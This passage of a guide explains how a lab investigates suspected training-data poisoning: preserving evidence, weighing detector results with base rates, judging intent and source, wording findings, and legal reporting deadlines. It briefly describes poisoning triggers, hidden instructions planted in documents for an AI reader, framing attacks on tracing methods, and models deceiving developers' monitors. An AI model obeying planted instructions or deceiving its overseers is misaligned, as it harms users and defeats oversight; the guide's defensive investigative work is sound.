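The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident, including copies of the model's weights and the vector database, which holds the embeddings that a retrieval system searches. The framework also recommends a chain of custody, a record of who held each copy and when. The lab should save the model's raw answers too, because the same question may not produce the same answer again.

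If a failure is harming people, the lab should switch off the affected feature at once. This leaves the data in place, while some other containment measures destroy evidence. CoSAI's list of measures includes purging conversation histories and lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Without the history, nobody can replay the conversation, and a lower temperature may change how often the failure recurs.

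On the first day, the lab should ask data suppliers, web hosts and contractors to keep their upload and login records, which may otherwise disappear before the investigator needs them. It should do this even if it won't read the records until after the removal test. An investigator who starts with a distrusted supplier instead of that test will probably find something odd among 40,000 documents, whether or not it caused the failure.

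Investigators will sometimes have to go back a step. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) is a study of how analysts identify the people behind computer intrusions. The analysts consulted for it were unanimously sceptical of linear checklists. New details change the hypotheses, which then require more details. For example, if the failure continues after the lab removes the suspect documents, it should look again at which inputs trigger the failure.

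### What is a positive test worth?

Suppose a lab runs Shan and colleagues' check for failures that poisoning didn't cause, and the check classifies a failure as poisoning. The probability that this is correct depends partly on the base rate, the share of such failures that poisoning causes. It also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a positive result after poisoning divided by its probability after an ordinary error. The two combine as

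odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Shan and colleagues had no false alarms on 500 ordinary errors. If the true false-alarm rate were f, the chance of this would be (1 − f)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.6%, so 0.6% is a 95% upper bound on the rate. They don't separately report how often the check recognises a real attack. Their recall of at least 96.8% is the share of poisoned examples found, not of attacks detected, so a detection rate of 97% is only an assumption.

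With these figures, the likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.006, or about 160. If poisoning causes one failure in 1,000, a positive result raises the odds of poisoning from 1:999 to about 160:999, a probability of 14%. Among 100,000 failures, for example, the check would detect 97 of the 100 attacks and raise about 600 false alarms, so about 14% of the positive results would be correct. If poisoning causes one failure in 100, a positive result raises the probability of poisoning to 62%.

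| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 100 | Base rate 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 970 | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.6% | 160 | 14% | 62% | 95% |
| 3% | 32 | 3% | 25% | 78% |

The true false-alarm rate could be well below 0.6%, which would make a positive result more convincing. But the 500 errors came from five datasets, 100 from each. If the lab's model resembles only one of them, the relevant evidence is 100 trials without a false alarm, and the upper bound rises to about 3%.

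Accidental bad data is a bigger problem, because the check detects failures that depend on a distinct group of examples, whether or not someone planted them. Suppose that 100,000 failures include 100 caused by attacks and 1,000 caused by accidental bad batches, such as the mislabelled wolf photographs. If the check flags 97% of both groups and 0.6% of the remaining failures, it will flag about 1,660 in total. About 64% of these will come from a distinct group of bad examples, but only 6% will come from attacks.

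Nobody has a reliable base rate for poisoning, because the published cases are a biased sample. A lab can still raise the share of attacks among the failures it tests by excluding ordinary causes first. If one failure in 1,000 is an attack, and the lab correctly attributes 900 of the others to software faults or undertraining, one of the remaining 100 is an attack. This is another reason to check the prompt log before running a tracing program. But the remaining ordinary failures may be harder to tell from attacks, so the false-alarm rate may also rise.

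### Several tests may count as one

A lab that runs several tests on one failure can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the tests' errors are independent. If two tests each have a 97% detection rate and a 0.6% false-alarm rate, multiplying the ratios for two positive results gives about 26,000, which would raise the probability of poisoning from 1 in 1,000 to 96%.

But suppose an innocent failure that causes a false alarm on one test has a 50% chance of causing one on the other. The second positive result is then only about twice as likely after an attack as after a false alarm, so it roughly doubles the odds of an attack. The probability of an attack after two positive results is about 24%.

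Activation clustering, spectral signatures and Poison Forensics all look for examples that differ, inside the model, from the rest of the data, so the wolf photographs could trigger all three. An upload log is better corroboration than a second of these methods, because whatever caused a false alarm in one is unlikely to have changed the log too.

Error rates measured in experiments may also not apply to a real investigation. A lab will mostly test failures that already look suspicious, such as a specific wrong answer that keeps recurring. A larger share of these failures will come from distinct groups of honest data than in Shan and colleagues' random sample, so false alarms should be more common.

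The type of model matters too, since Poison Forensics did much worse on code than on images. On images, it worked well even against attackers who knew how it worked. In one test, Shan and colleagues added 10,000 altered clean images to a face-recognition dataset to confuse the clustering. Precision fell only to 94.1%, while the attack's success rate dropped from 99.8% to 21%.

To show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a lab would need about 3,000 past failures with known innocent causes and no false alarms among them, so most labs will have to use a rougher estimate.

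### What supports a finding of intent?

Coordination is fairly good evidence of intent, because independent mistakes rarely happen together. If 30 new accounts upload the same false page within an hour, somebody probably organised it. But the uploaders may have innocently copied the same source, such as a press release, so the investigator should check whether the accounts also share a payment method or a login network.

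Signs of concealment can also help distinguish poisoning from error. Rid and Buchanan argue that an intruder's efforts to avoid detection can reveal intentions and fear of reprisal. They distinguish common precautions, such as encrypting stolen files, from rarer and harder ones, such as changing the times in a log. Similarly, it is not unusual for a contributor to use a privacy service, but falsifying an upload date is grounds for suspicion.

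Some content seems designed to influence a model, such as a page with hidden instructions or 250 documents that pair a meaningless string with the same output. The investigator should ask whether the suspicious feature has any other use. It is hard to find one for white text on a white background.

Evidence that a particular party benefited from an error counts for more when something directly links that party to the error, such as payments from the fraudulent phone line. The amount of harm can also mislead. Rid and Buchanan point out that a minor power cut caused by a cyberattack could be a warning, a failed attempt at something larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. Similarly, a planted page that affected only one answer could be a failed campaign or somebody's experiment.

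An admission is strong evidence if the person knows details that only the culprit should know. Otherwise, it may come from someone who wants attention. The lab should therefore keep the exact trigger and the names of the poisoned files private until it has interviewed any suspects.

Even with good evidence of intent, an account name may not identify who was responsible. Rid and Buchanan describe how the security company CrowdStrike investigated a hacker who used the name "cpyy". A researcher linked the name to a person through registration data, then linked that person to a Chinese army building in Shanghai through photographs in their online album. The photographs mattered because they came from a different source than the evidence of the intrusions.

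Rid and Buchanan call the range of available sources the "aperture" of an investigation, which they consider especially important for questions about motive. In 1998, investigators discovered that intruders had been stealing files from the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities. They attributed the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, but only after adding intercepted communications, human informants and past aerial or satellite images of suspected buildings to the computer evidence. An AI lab doesn't have these powers. It can examine its own staff's access and ask suppliers for records, but it may need the police to find out who was paying a contractor.

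### False flags and human review

An attacker can frame someone by planting bad data through a stolen account. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could also design an input that makes the tracing method blame an innocent data provider. The attacker would need access to the training data and would have to solve a harder mathematical problem than in an ordinary run-time attack. Shan and colleagues did not test how well this would work.

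As a check, the investigator can trace other reports of the same wrong answer from unrelated users. If only one person's input leads to the supplier, the investigator should find out who that person is and how they came across the failure.

Investigators should also consider how hard each clue is to fake. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang and Spanish-language settings in a spying program called Careto. Rid and Buchanan say a sophisticated attacker could fake such clues fairly easily, and that working hours are easy to fake too, though they still consider language worth analysing. In a poisoning case, an attacker could add a comment in a foreign language in a minute. Fabricating two years of useful contributions from one account would take much longer, although an attacker could steal an existing account.

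Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision, and they think assigning blame requires an effective record of where the data came from. A lab can set a supplier's data aside for a week without much harm, but it should not end the contract or name the supplier publicly based on a tracing score alone. The reviewer needs to see the flagged documents, the origin records and the control test results, because reviewing only the score adds very little. The supplier should also have a chance to reply.

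Ideally, the reviewer should come from outside the team that did the tracing. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts may interpret evidence to fit what they or their managers expect. When the stakes are high, they suggest a red team, a separate group that rechecks the original team's work or repeats the whole process. A lab embarrassed by a failure may prefer to blame an attacker, so its investigators should write down the competing explanations and what each predicts before they run the tests.

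AI tools can help summarise the evidence, but CoSAI warns that attackers may target these tools too. For example, a planted document might contain instructions for the model that reads it. CoSAI suggests running the tools in an isolated environment.

### How to word the findings

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, and expect uncertainty to grow as an investigation moves from technical facts to motives. They recommend the practice, common in intelligence work, of using graded words to express how probable a conclusion is. A report on suspected poisoning should grade cause, source and intent separately, because the evidence for one may be much stronger than for another. The following scale is one possibility:

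| Wording | Cause | Source | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | The data fit the failure, but nobody has run a removal test | The records fit this source and others | Somebody gained, or the content seems designed for a model |
| Likely | Removing the data ends the failure, and removing an equally large random set doesn't | The records point to one account but have a gap | At least two independent kinds of evidence, with no equally good innocent explanation |
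| Very likely | The result repeats, and restoring the data brings the failure back | Hashes and logs cover every step | Messages, payments or a detailed admission, confirmed by separate records |

The lab should also assign each word an approximate probability range, such as 10–70% for "possible", 70–95% for "likely" and above 95% for "very likely". Otherwise readers will supply their own. On this scale, the 14% and 62% results calculated earlier both make poisoning only "possible". If the evidence doesn't support any of these grades, the report should call the question undetermined.

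For the bank's wrong phone number, the conclusion might read: "The help page edited in March very likely caused the wrong answer. The edit very likely came from the contractor's account, but it is undetermined who was using the account. It is possible that this person entered the wrong number deliberately." This is a weaker claim than "criminals poisoned our assistant", but each sentence can be checked against its own evidence.

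Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more of the evidence makes a finding more credible and lets other people improve it, but publication also alerts the attacker. Careto's operators shut it down within an hour of Kaspersky's report, so a lab should copy public pages and account histories before it announces anything.

### Incident plans and legal deadlines

CoSAI's framework follows the usual stages of computer security work: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, recovery, and a review afterwards. It includes sample plans for responding to training-data poisoning and attacks on retrieval stores. Its advice on preserving evidence suits a poisoning inquiry well, but its system for classifying incidents is less suitable.

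CoSAI asks responders to confirm that they have a security incident and assign it to a category during initial triage, before the main investigation. The categories include data poisoning and backdoors, but not undertraining or honest label errors. CoSAI also lists poisoning and ordinary changes in the environment as possible causes of the same drift signal, so a monitoring alert alone can't establish the category. Labs should add a "cause undetermined" category and use it until they have run a removal test.

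A developer may have to report an incident before its investigation ends. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both laws require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

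Few poisoning cases would qualify. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the California law use the same four categories, and both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control
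- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The bank's wrong phone number would not count, even if customers lost their savings. Judging by the public accounts, none of the eight published cases would count either. A backdoor that made a large model deceive its developer's monitors might count even if it injured no one. It is less clear whether poisoned training data could count as unauthorised alteration of the weights, because the developer itself ran the training that changed them.

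For incidents that qualify, 72 hours should be enough to preserve evidence, reproduce the failure and check recent software changes. A lab could also finish a removal test on a retrieval system. Tracing training data can be quick if everything is ready. Shan and colleagues used five machines to trace a failure in a face-recognition model in about 50 minutes. Fifteen days might also allow time to retrain a small model and get a supplier's records.

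Finding the person responsible and their motive can take much longer. The US Defense Department began supporting the FBI's investigation of the 1998 intrusions only in early 1999. Rid and Buchanan expect attribution to get worse when investigators have less time, so a deadline could encourage a lab to name a culprit too early.

Neither law requires a developer to identify the cause or the culprit in an incident report. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend a report if they learn more. A sensible first report describes the failure and, if the cause is undetermined, states that.

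Developers may still have a reason to blame an attacker. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists maximum New York penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) shows that a large developer can still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. A regulator hearing this argument should ask for the removal test and the origin records. The public will rarely be able to check this evidence, because New York and California both exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second law that would require independent, state-licensed audits, so someone other than the developer could check such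 claims.
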